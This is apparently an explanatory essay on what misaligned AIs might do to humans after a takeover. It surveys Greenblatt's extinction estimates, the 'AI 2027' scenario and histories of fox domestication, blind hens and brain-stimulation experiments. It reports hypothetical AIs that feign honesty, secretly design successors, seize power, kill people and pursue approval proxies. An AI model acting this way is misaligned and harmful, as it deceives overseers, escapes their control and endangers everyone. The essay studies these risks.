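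They compare such an AI to a nature lover who would remove mosquitoes. Given the power, she would at least anaesthetise animals while insect larvae ate through their flesh, if she let the larvae exist at all. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans "probably would have some edits it wants to make to those humans".

Soares had made much the same point in 2023 in reply to Christiano. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to alter whatever it kept to suit its own preferences, which would leave an imitation of humanity, and he did not count that as sparing anyone.

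The conservation analogy makes some editing seem likely but does not show which edits an AI would make. An AI might prefer people who are tidy, truthful, numerous or very small. Contentment is a more likely target than most of these, because developers train chatbots partly on whether people are satisfied with them. If training leaves an AI with any preference about people's condition, a preference for satisfied people is an obvious candidate. This reasoning only supports ranking contentment above other alterations, and does not make alteration itself likely.

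Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways in which an AI might try to give free people what they want and fail. It could let humanity develop but nudge that development in directions the AI chose. It could hold everyone for ever to the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. It could satisfy spite and vengeance as diligently as love. It could count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They expect that events will never start down this path and that, if they do, the route will be much weirder.

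Other participants worried that such an AI might also have harmful preferences. One asked why an AI with a trillionth part of respect for weak agents would not also have a trillionth part of other human traits, such as enjoying arbitrary power over others. That person thought dying might be better than whatever this mix of desires produced, and feared readers would take Christiano's argument to promise a small utopia. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and that the AI's preferences of this kind could outweigh a trillionth part of kindness. But he thought training gave an AI far less reason to develop spite than evolution gave humans.

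### A slight preference and a small budget

This assumes that a slight concern would affect what the AI does. A reader of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research argued that it usually would not. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit money on apples. If she also likes variety, she may still buy only her five favourite fruits and no apples. Similarly, if sparing the Earth means giving up one galaxy, an AI may lose only a billionth of what it can reach, but that is still a hundred billion stars. An AI that only slightly prefers a world with people in it would take the galaxy.

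Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources on keeping people alive, however much those resources would buy, and not a slight preference like the shopper's. He finds it natural for caring to work like a small budget, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

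Another reader's figures show how much this matters. Suppose an AI counts each killing of a living human as a loss of 1 and the use of a star as a gain of 1,000. Killing all eight billion people would then be a loss of 8 billion, equal to the gain from 8 million stars. The AI would delay its expansion to spare them if it lost fewer stars than that, but it would kill everyone to avoid losing a whole galaxy. An AI that reserved one ten-billionth of its resources for people would not weigh their lives against stars. If it could reach ten billion galaxies, it would use one of them for people.

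The objector granted that some humans behave as if they had such budgets, but thought the idea described an agent trained by reinforcement learning poorly. Greenblatt thought it plausible that an AI's preferences would not be simply proportional to the matter it controls, and might be very inhuman. Neither could point to evidence, since nobody has trained an agent that could choose between people and a galaxy.

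The same reader added that if small motivations count, strange ones should count too. An AI might want to use the Earth to grow the economy, save the ecosystem or create rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for such aims, and that keeping people alive while doing something else with the Earth would take few resources. This is a fair reply when the strange aim concerns the planet, because the AI can move people into shelters, but it fails when the aim concerns people, because the AI would still want to act on them wherever they were.

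### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research on deaths from AI takeover are the most detailed attempt to put numbers on these arguments, though he calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent, and he expects about half of the people now alive to die. He was partly answering those who think a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

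He starts with industrial expansion, which he agrees would kill everyone if AIs had no motive to prevent it. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that they would have at least a small motive. It might come from their own preferences, or from trade with others who want humans to survive. These others could be aliens the AIs eventually meet, or distant parties they can never contact. In the second case, called acausal trade, each side keeps its part of a bargain because it predicts that the other will.

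He gives about a 20 per cent chance that small motives would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AIs might be racing and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never act on its small motives, much as human organisations rarely attend to very small priorities, even ones that would take little effort. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so he estimates about a 70 per cent chance that small motives exist and suffice. He adds a little for the possibility of stronger motives, and for AIs that do not want to expand fast. The remaining risk appears in the first row of the table.

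| Cause of death, given a takeover | Effect short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die (including extinction) | 15% |
| AIs with active aims about people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. Since 0.75 × 0.35 is about 0.26, the expected share of people who die is roughly half.

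The middle row covers engineered contentment. Greenblatt thinks an AI might acquire aims about people, or about some proxy that involves them, because humans are so prominent in its training. He keeps the numbers low because he expects an AI that reflected on its aims to settle on something less specific than the condition of the particular humans now alive. Habryka made a similar argument against lasting kindness. If reflection removes an AI's special interest in living people, it should remove the wish to protect them as well as the wish to meddle with them, which would make people less likely to be altered and more likely to be dead. Trade could still protect them. In the comments, Greenblatt guessed that about 60 per cent of the hope came from trade and 40 per cent from AIs' own concern.

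Trade might not protect people from being altered, however. One commenter thought many buyers would want to help humans, but not exactly as humans wanted, and might pay for "a pretty nice zoo that is also optimized for some other stuff". Other buyers might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living one. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people would consider about as bad as death.

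He revised his views in the discussion under Redwood Research's essay. At one point he put the chance that AIs would be kind enough to want humans alive at roughly 50 per cent. In another comment he gave a chance of about 35 per cent that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to it. He gave a chance of about 75 per cent that trade would provide the incentive, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, to about 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent, and said that many of the changes came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

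A 2026 reply to Greenblatt put the expected share of people killed in a takeover at about 89 per cent. It argued that an AI strong enough to kill billions would usually kill everyone, just as fatal airliner crashes seldom kill about half the people on board. It also argued that present AIs tend to misbehave erratically, so a misaligned one might never calculate what resources sparing people would take. If that is right, Christiano's argument is much weaker, because it depends on an AI noticing how few resources it would need to keep people alive. An erratic AI would also be less likely to sustain the careful alteration of billions of brains.

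### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt's estimates use a broad definition of death that includes people whom an AI has altered without consent, if they would consider the change as bad as death or have become extremely different people. Soares does not count a facsimile as survival, which also puts altered people among the dead. Christiano's claim also concerns outcomes that people would consider as bad as death, so the three largely agree on how to classify such a world but disagree about its probability.

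Greenblatt expects humanity to go extinct in about 25 of every 100 AI takeovers, and in about four of those 25 because of an AI with active aims about people. He does not say how many of the four involve killing people and how many involve rewiring them. If all four involved rewiring, people would still be physically alive in each, and counting extinctions by physical death alone would give about 21 instead of 25. His 8 per cent chance of many deaths from such aims might also include worlds in which few people physically died.

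Greenblatt's survivors may include people whom an AI has changed more mildly. A woman who has lost some of her restlessness but kept her opinions and friends might not be an extremely different person or consider the change as bad as death. If so, Greenblatt would count her as a survivor. Neither he nor Christiano estimates how many survivors would be altered in this way, so readers can't infer from "half of people survive" how many would be unaltered.

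The definition also has to rely on the person's judgement before the change, since afterwards almost nobody would consider it as bad as death. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent (scanning their brain and running it as a computer program) as death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. One commenter suggested that an AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a meagre life on Earth and a far richer one as an upload. Most might choose the upload, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". An AI that controlled people's living conditions could obtain consent to a contentment treatment in the same way, by making life without it miserable enough.

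The definition doesn't cover slow changes across generations. If an AI left alone everyone alive today but bred their descendants for docility, it would have modified no existing person without consent, and today's people would die of old age. Whether Greenblatt would call humanity extinct after 300 years of such breeding, roughly ten generations, would depend on whether the docile descendants still counted as human.

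## Human-like creatures made to approve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that kills nearly everyone and then builds docile creatures of its own, which avoids the centuries it would need to breed people for docility. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote the scenario with three co-authors. They repeatedly asked what would happen next and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of increasingly capable AI agents, and it has two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control of its AIs. In the other, the racing ending, it carries on.

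### What happens to people first

By late 2029 in the racing ending, an AI called Consensus-1 effectively runs the world. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people without work receive a luxurious income. Some people are still frightened or unhappy, but most occupy themselves with new and extremely exciting entertainment. The AI has calmed people by improving their circumstances, without altering anyone.

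In early 2030, Consensus-1 runs out of unoccupied land for its factories. It builds around people for about three months, then quietly spreads a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few who survive. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. According to a footnote, this means that "arguably" only a few people have died.

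By 2035, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth, and bioengineered human-like beings, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", live among them. They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. In this ending, the AI has replaced people with creatures that resemble them rather than making living people content. Whether these replacements or the stored copies could count as survivors is a separate question.

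*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a reply to the scenario, comes closer to engineered contentment. In it, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that a superintelligence would need a biological weapon. The researcher expects the AI to start using tools more efficient than humans and to move the existing people into "hyperdomestication programs", though it might also kill people when necessary. The researcher likes the corgi comparison but thinks it "probably doesn't go far enough". The reply does not describe what the programs would do to people.

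These predictions are weak as forecasts. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls the ending "downright terrifying" and describes the scenario as a very effective work of fiction, crafted to look like science. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and they give the creatures only one sentence and a footnote. The predictions are still useful as a worked example because the scenario explains in unusual detail how an AI could come to want such creatures.

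### Drives left over from training

The creatures exist to satisfy "some of Agent-4's drives". Agent-4 is an earlier AI that is better than any human at AI research, and it secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Consensus-1 is a compromise between Agent-5 and a Chinese rival, so the world it builds reflects what Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart wanted.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not name those drives. The most likely candidate is impressing automated evaluation systems, which another footnote lists, along with research and coding, among the things Agent-4 did often in training and still tends to do. Creatures that approve of every readout would keep giving Agent-4 good evaluations.

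In *AI 2027*, the model's drives develop in stages. It first learns to predict text, which gives it a good grasp of human concepts. OpenBrain then successfully trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training on long, difficult tasks distorts what it has learned. For example, its idea of honesty loosens so that it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie.

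That training also turns means into ends. A model whose goal is to be a good assistant at first gathers information, acquires resources and flatters people because doing so helps it assist. But working out the connection each time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habits. Similarly, a man who saves carefully for retirement may find, once retired, that he cannot bring himself to spend.

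Agent-4 begins as a copy of a model with these habits and goes through much more intense training. Its evaluators can check only a narrow range of its claims, so for the rest, training rewards merely looking honest. It ends up liking to succeed at tasks, learn and gain influence, and it cares about humanity's preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects.

The chatbots trained on users' clicks also learned to win approval they had not earned, but their users could still withhold it. On this reading, Agent-4's drive no longer depends on who approves or why. The *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion document to AI 2027, lists this type of motive, a goal merely correlated with reward, among its hypotheses. The others include the goals the developers intended, an unintended version of those goals, and reward itself.

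The account leaves unclear why the approving creatures should look human or work in offices, since most of the evaluators in Agent-4's training were other AIs. One possible reason is that Agent-4 inherited its habits from Agent-3, which already had a strong bias towards doing what looked good to its human overseers.

### Whether reflection would remove the drive

A reader put two objections to Kokotajlo and colleagues. The first was that present AIs also have a messy collection of drives, but theirs are entangled with human ethics, and their training includes literature and philosophy with good arguments against killing everybody. The reader asked when and why such principles disappear in the story.

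The second objection concerned the human-like creatures. Agent-4 has not finished working out what it wants when it designs Agent-5. If it eventually wants a world that includes something human-shaped, then killing all the humans looks like a mistake that a faithful successor should not have made. Taking power from people and keeping them alive would have satisfied that desire more efficiently than killing them and building imitations.

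In its reply, the team conceded that it was very uncertain about which goals AIs would have, and that it had depicted one grim possibility, in which any concern for living people gives way to something else. An AI that simply added up value might kill everyone to expand 0.01 per cent faster. An AI with a rule against killing might find a loophole, such as treating the deaths as an unforeseeable side effect of deploying Agent-5. But the team also thought it quite plausible that such AIs would care enough to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps with decent though strange and powerless lives. The story would then end in a dystopia or a utopia, depending on the details of the AIs' values.

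This answers the question about killing better than the question about the drive. An AI that could examine its own motives might still keep a wish for applause after recognising it as a by-product of training, just as people who learn why sexual desire evolved still feel it. Agent-4 also postpones the examination. It can't tell its real goals from its stray urges, so it has Agent-5 protect its freedom to grow in whatever ways it turns out to want. Every drive stays in place until Agent-4 examines it, and it might never bother to examine one that takes only a few office buildings to satisfy.

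Approval from a creature that cannot disapprove carries no information. An actor would get little pleasure from a machine that clapped at every performance. If Agent-4 wants to do work that a competent judge would admire, the creatures are useless to it because it needs judges who can disapprove. If training has left it wanting only the signs of approval, the creatures are ideal. Reflection might move an AI from wanting the signs of approval to wanting to do admirable work, which would give it a reason to leave human judgement alone. Nobody knows whether reflection would have this effect.

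### Breeding foxes for tameness

Nobody recorded how wolves became dogs. The closest thing to a record is an experiment on silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued it after he died and described its first 40 years in *American Scientist* in 1999.

The researchers began with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a commercial fur farm. Every month, from the age of one month until six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then sorted the pups into three classes. The lowest class held foxes that fled or bit, the middle class those that tolerated handling, and the top class those that wagged their tails and whined. The researchers did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from inheritance. They allowed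 only about one male in 20 and one female in five to breed.

By the sixth generation some pups were seeking people out, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. The team added a new class for them, the "elite", which made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations.

Such strict selection works quickly, as a rough calculation shows. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males average about 2.06 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread) above the mean and the tamest 20 per cent of females about 1.40, so the parents average 1.73. If a third of the variation is heritable, the pups keep a third of that advantage, about 0.58. Ten generations at that rate would move the average by nearly six standard deviations, making an ordinary pup tamer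 than virtually any fox in the original population. In real breeding, progress usually slows as selection uses up the available variation.

The team selected only for behaviour, but other traits changed too. Some foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, and some in later generations had shorter legs and tails. Pups began to fear unfamiliar things at a later age. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting blood levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a comparison group. This suggests that breeding had changed the foxes' drives, in the sense used for altered people, by making them less frightened and not merely better at tolerating fear.

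In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticised a popular reading of Belyaev's fox experiment. His foxes descended from animals that Canadian farmers had been breeding since the late nineteenth century, and some traits credited to the experiment, including white patches, had already appeared on those farms. The experiment therefore did not start with wild animals, and selection for tameness may not have produced the changes in appearance. Trut and two colleagues disputed the comparison with the Canadian foxes. The criticism weakens the behavioural result less, because the selected foxes became much tamer than unselected foxes from similar farm stock, though earlier generations in captivity may have begun that change before the experiment.

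### Hens that mind crowding less

When farm animals suffer from their living conditions, a farmer can change either the conditions or the animals. In *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995), the philosopher Bernard Rollin argued that altering an animal's nature is not wrong in itself, provided the altered animals are no worse off than the ones they replace. He still thought improving the conditions was better.

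Another philosopher, Paul Thompson, pressed the question further in a 2008 article, *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*. Egg producers often keep hens in crowded buildings, where the birds injure one another by pecking. A strain of chickens that are blind from birth seems less troubled by crowding. If only the animals' welfare matters, switching to blind hens seems kind, yet most people find the idea repugnant. Thompson called this the blind chicken problem. He found the repugnance hard to justify with the usual arguments and equally hard to dismiss.

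Suppose a sighted hen's life is worth 2 in a crowded barn and 10 in a spacious one, while a blind hen's life is worth 4 in the crowded barn and 6 in the spacious one. Blindness makes a hen's life better by 2 in the crowded barn but worse by 4 in the spacious one, and both kinds of hen do better with more space. The case for blind hens works only if the barn will stay crowded, and the farmer who would buy them decides how crowded it is. After a takeover, an AI would likewise control the conditions that made altering people look like a kindness.

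Clare Palmer replied to Thompson in 2011 that it is hard to say whom the breeding harms. A hen bred blind could not have hatched sighted, because a different hen would have hatched instead. If her life is worth living, the breeder has not made her worse off. Peter Sandøe and colleagues argued in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (2014) that even people who care only about welfare have reasons to worry about blind hens, since the promised gains may not appear. But they thought appeals to the animal's nature or rights were no more convincing than welfare arguments in solving the problem.

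The evidence on actual hens is mixed. In a 1985 study, Ali and Cheng found that blind hens laid at least as well as sighted ones, ate less and had feathers in better condition. Collins and colleagues reported in 2011 that blind chickens pecked less at their surroundings and stayed less close to other birds, and that some walked in circles or pecked at the air. Egg and feed figures are useful to a farmer, and intact feathers do suggest less pecking, but someone judging welfare by these measures alone would miss the behaviour that Collins and colleagues found, and could have concluded that blindness had not harmed the hens.

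### Docility because it is convenient

A farmer can prefer quiet hens without any view about what is good for them. Egg producers in many countries trim chicks' beaks to limit injuries, and cattle breeders favour calm animals partly because handlers are less likely to get hurt. An AI could likewise want docile people without having any theory of human welfare. It would not be acting on a misunderstanding of happiness, so teaching it more about happiness would not change its plans.

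The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that an AI bent on its own survival would be far more likely to domesticate humans than to exterminate them. It would know that it depended on people to pay for its servers and replace its cooling fans, and it would expect fierce resistance if it tried to kill everyone. It would do better to reward human partners and let everyone else become dependent on it, as people gradually turned wolves into companions.

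That argument holds only while the AI needs people. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, AI-run factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, and within two years people are just in the way. At that point, having no people is more convenient for the AI than having compliant ones, unless it has some reason to keep them. Kokotajlo's Consensus-1 flatters and entertains people while they could still cause it trouble, then kills them.

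If the AI does have a reason to keep people, it may have to decide how docile to make them. A comment on *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the AI kept people for their insight in unusual situations, leaving them too much autonomy would risk rebellion, while taking away too much could destroy the insight. It also warns that controlling who has children has historically caused unrest. But an AI with superintelligent guards would have little to fear from a rebellion, so the risk would matter mostly to an AI that was not yet secure.

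An AI that only wants people to be easy to keep may change more than their docility, even if it stops once they are docile enough. Belyaev and Trut selected foxes only for a friendly reaction to humans, but the animals' stress hormones and the age at which they first showed fear also changed. Similarly, an AI that only wanted people to be less aggressive could unintentionally make them less ambitious or curious.

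### Where the comparison with animals fails

The fox experiment, like the breeding of dogs from wolves, changed a population without changing any individual animal. To breed people as strictly, an AI would have to stop about 19 men in 20 and four women in five from having children. At 25 years per generation, ten generations would take about 250 years, and fewer than one in five fox pups belonged to the elite class by the tenth generation. Changing genes or brains directly would be much faster, but the results of breeding are not evidence that it would work.

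Breeders also depend on the variation they find. Belyaev could breed from the friendliest foxes because some foxes were already less fearful than others. The creatures in *AI 2027* are bioengineered, so they need not resemble even the tamest humans who ever lived, or have any human ancestors. Comparing them to corgis, which descend from wolves, makes them seem more closely related to people than the story requires.

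The most important difference is that people can understand a proposed alteration and refuse it in advance, while animals cannot. Nobody can ask a hen whether she would accept blindness in exchange for less distress, so the philosophers have to argue about her interests from outside. Consensus-1 has billions of stored brain scans, and could presumably work out from them what the dead would have thought of its approving creatures. An AI that altered people for convenience would also know their answer, but its motive would not require it to take any notice.

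## Patients whose mood was changed by electrodes or surgery

Since the 1930s, doctors have operated on many thousands of patients in ways that changed their moods, drives or judgement. The doctors were nearly always trying to treat an illness, and none set out to make a whole population content. But their patients provide the most direct evidence on whether anyone could produce contentment by acting on a human brain, and unlike foxes and hens, they can describe what the alteration feels like.

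### Rats that pressed a lever

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, implanted electrodes in rats' brains. By his own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he had planned to explore a region that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he let a rat wander in an open space and pressed a button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

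Olds and a student, Peter Milner, then gave rats a lever that delivered the current. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), they reported that the rats worked for the current much as hungry rats work for food. *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021), a short history of wireheading, gives their rate as 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds. Some of Olds's rats later reached 5,000 an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to the Macmillan textbook figure *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

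The effect depended on where the electrode was. One early experiment used 76 electrodes scattered through the middle and front of rats' brains. At 36 of the points the rats stimulated themselves repeatedly, at 11 they avoided the current, and at the other 29 they did neither.

None of the rats died in the original experiments, though a rumour soon spread that they had pressed the lever until they starved. A 1971 study did seem to show that rats would choose stimulation over food to the point of starvation.

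Olds called the sites "pleasure centers", and the name stuck. But pressing a lever shows only that an animal is driven to press it. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds left open whether the sites had anything like pleasure in common.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began recording patients' reactions to brain stimulation in 1952. He thought schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion, and he was especially interested in the septal region, a small area deep in the front of the brain. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, by the journalist John Horgan, repeats Heath's claim that stimulating this region could relieve depression, delusions and suicidal urges, sometimes for a long time. Most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and he left the electrodes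 in their heads for days at first and later for years, according to a book that Horgan quotes. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that the patients did feel pleasure, but that the treatment did little for their illness and complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

Heath's group also adapted the lever experiment for people. In a study published in 1963, they implanted electrodes in eight brain structures of a 35-year-old man and gave him a lever and a button. The researchers had labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive" and kept changing which one the controls activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses this experiment as a clear example of mind control. Two other patients, B-10 and B-12, also had buttons, and they reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it.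 One of Heath's subjects called the sensation "better than sex".

The best-known patient is B-19. José Delgado had suggested at a 1961 symposium that electrodes could change sexual preferences, and Heath later tried it. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes B-19 as a 24-year-old with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Septal stimulation made him euphoric, relaxed, confident and sexually motivated. The researchers then tried to make him associate these feelings with women. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that they showed him a pornographic film while he masturbated under stimulation, and later hired a 21-year-old sex worker to have sex with him after a session.

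Heath maintained that the man stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. The Next Web's history finds no evidence that the treatment worked. Even if the patient reported a change, he was reporting it to a psychiatrist who wanted to hear it and had a great deal of power over him.

The experiment was an abuse even by the standards of Heath's own profession, which expected doctors to treat what made a patient suffer. American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a disorder in 1972, but the man's most urgent problem was that he wanted to kill himself. It is also hard to see how a suicidal inpatient could freely agree to have his desires changed. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains* reports similarly unethical work earlier in Heath's career, when he tested a "brainwashing" drug for the CIA on animals and on a prisoner, though he denied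 the prisoner test for decades.

This medical case comes closest to deliberate value modification. Heath used pleasure to change what a man wanted, and he thought the result was an improvement. An AI with a proxy for happiness might instead pursue pleasure as an end in itself.

### The woman who wore a sore on her finger

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain and had given her a device to control the current. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use the device compulsively.

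Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes at length a case report by Portenoy and colleagues on a woman with a brain implant. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over two years she also developed anxiety attacks, a feeling of being detached from herself, bouts of compulsive drinking and almost complete inactivity. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

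According to the original report, the woman felt erotic sensations mixed with an undercurrent of anxiety when doctors stimulated her in the clinic. She was extremely thirsty, felt hot and cold by turns, and did not reach orgasm. Later retellings make her sound happier. The science writer Lone Frank, in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, writes that the stimulation felt so good that the woman ignored every other discomfort.

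### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has an explanation for why somebody might spend two years pressing a button that made her anxious. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he separates two processes that people usually experience together. "Liking" is the brain's pleasure reaction to something. "Wanting" is a pull towards something, which makes it seem urgent and hard to ignore. "Wanting" differs from an ordinary considered desire. A man who has given up smoking may have decided he never wants another cigarette, and may know that he wouldn't enjoy one, but still feel a strong pull when he smells smoke.

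Much of the evidence comes from rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats make characteristic mouth movements when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads at something bitter, so researchers can measure "liking" separately from how hard an animal works for food. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a part of the brain that rats will work to have stimulated. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their faces showed no extra "liking" for sweet tastes, and if anything the taste seemed to disgust them. Conversely, when researchers destroyed almost all of the dopamine neurons in rats' reward systems, leaving about 1 per cent of the normal dopamine level, the animals' "liking" reactions to sweetness were unchanged.

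Berridge and his colleagues suggest that the electrodes in two famous human cases may have produced intense "wanting" and little pleasure. B-19 pressed his button thousands of times and protested when the researchers took it away. But the published reports never quote him saying that it felt nice, and the current made him want sex, though it was no substitute for it. The woman with the thalamic electrode mainly described thirst and anxiety.

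This reading is plausible, but it can't settle what the patients felt. Moan and Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, though they didn't quote him saying so, and other patients of Heath's described their pleasure emphatically. The lack of an exclamation in a 1972 journal article is weak evidence that nobody made one. But frequent button-pressing is also weak evidence of pleasure, and most early claims about pleasure electrodes relied on it.

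Real pleasure also seems to be harder to produce than craving. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes the brain systems that generate pleasure as much more restricted than researchers had thought. In rats, injecting an opioid drug into certain spots can double the "liking" reaction to sugar. Each spot is about a cubic millimetre, which might correspond to a cubic centimetre in a human brain. Blocking either of two such spots stops an injection in the other from having any effect, so both have to be active together.

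The difference between craving stimulation and enjoying it matters for an AI that has to judge whether it has made people happy. If it measured happiness by how often people choose a treatment, or how upset they are when it stops, it would conclude that the woman with the sore finger was very happy. An AI that optimised for this proxy could fill the world with people who craved stimulation all day and got little joy from it. They would not be content, but the AI's records would look the same as if they were.

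### Lobotomy and docility

Surgeons had already changed the temperaments of many more people by lobotomy, which cuts or destroys connections between the front of the brain and the rest of it. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935. He judged seven of his first 20 patients cured, seven improved and six no better, but he had followed most of them for only a few weeks. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1949.

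Walter Freeman, a neurologist, brought lobotomy to the United States. In the 1940s he developed a version in which the operator pushed a pick-like instrument through the thin bone above each eye, which took minutes and required no surgeon. By common estimates, 40,000 or more Americans had lobotomies. An official survey of England and Wales counted more than 10,000 operations between 1942 and 1954. Of the patients with a recorded outcome, about 41 per cent had recovered or greatly improved, 28 per cent had improved slightly, 25 per cent had not changed, 2 per cent were worse and 4 per cent had died.

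These figures depend on what counted as improvement. Before effective drugs arrived in the 1950s, mental hospitals were overcrowded, and many patients were violent, terrified or in constant distress. The operation often calmed them, and some went home or back to simple work. Its advocates counted these changes as success because they were visible and families and nurses were grateful for them. Many patients had also become passive, tactless or childlike, and could no longer plan or concentrate as well as before. Freeman knew that patients lost part of their personality and thought the loss was often worth it. The patients' own opinions carried less weight, and the operation had damaged the judgement behind them.

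Lobotomy mostly took away agitation and initiative, and did not usually make people blissful. As far as observers could tell, patients kept most of their ordinary capacity for pleasure, although their judgement suffered. The operation is therefore closer to what an AI would do to make people easy to keep than to what it would do to make them happy.

Psychiatric surgery later declined, which *A Brief History of Cerebellar Neurostimulation* attributes to a movement against coercive psychiatry and to new drugs. The doctors who had performed lobotomies had not generally concluded from observing their own patients that the operation had failed.

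### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

In modern deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device under the skin, usually below the collarbone. Unlike a lobotomy, the treatment is adjustable and largely reversible. More than 130,000 people had received it by 2017, most of them for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, according to *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (Christen and Müller, 2017).

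In the best-documented case of a patient asking for more happiness, a 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The stimulation had worked fairly well. When the stimulator's battery needed changing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Frank reports the results in Nautilus.

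| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he could barely control the ecstasy, and his anxiety came back. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which also used less battery power. The next day, as he was about to go home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead.

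Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that moods should have room to rise and fall. The man gave in, came to a few check-ups and then disappeared. Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in "How Happy Is Too Happy?" in 2012. They found no convincing objection in principle to making healthy people happier with electrodes, but they objected in practice because nobody had shown that it benefited anyone, it could do severe harm, and it was expensive. The device cost about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. They also pointed out that patients don't decide how to set a heart pacemaker. Frank answers that few patients understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

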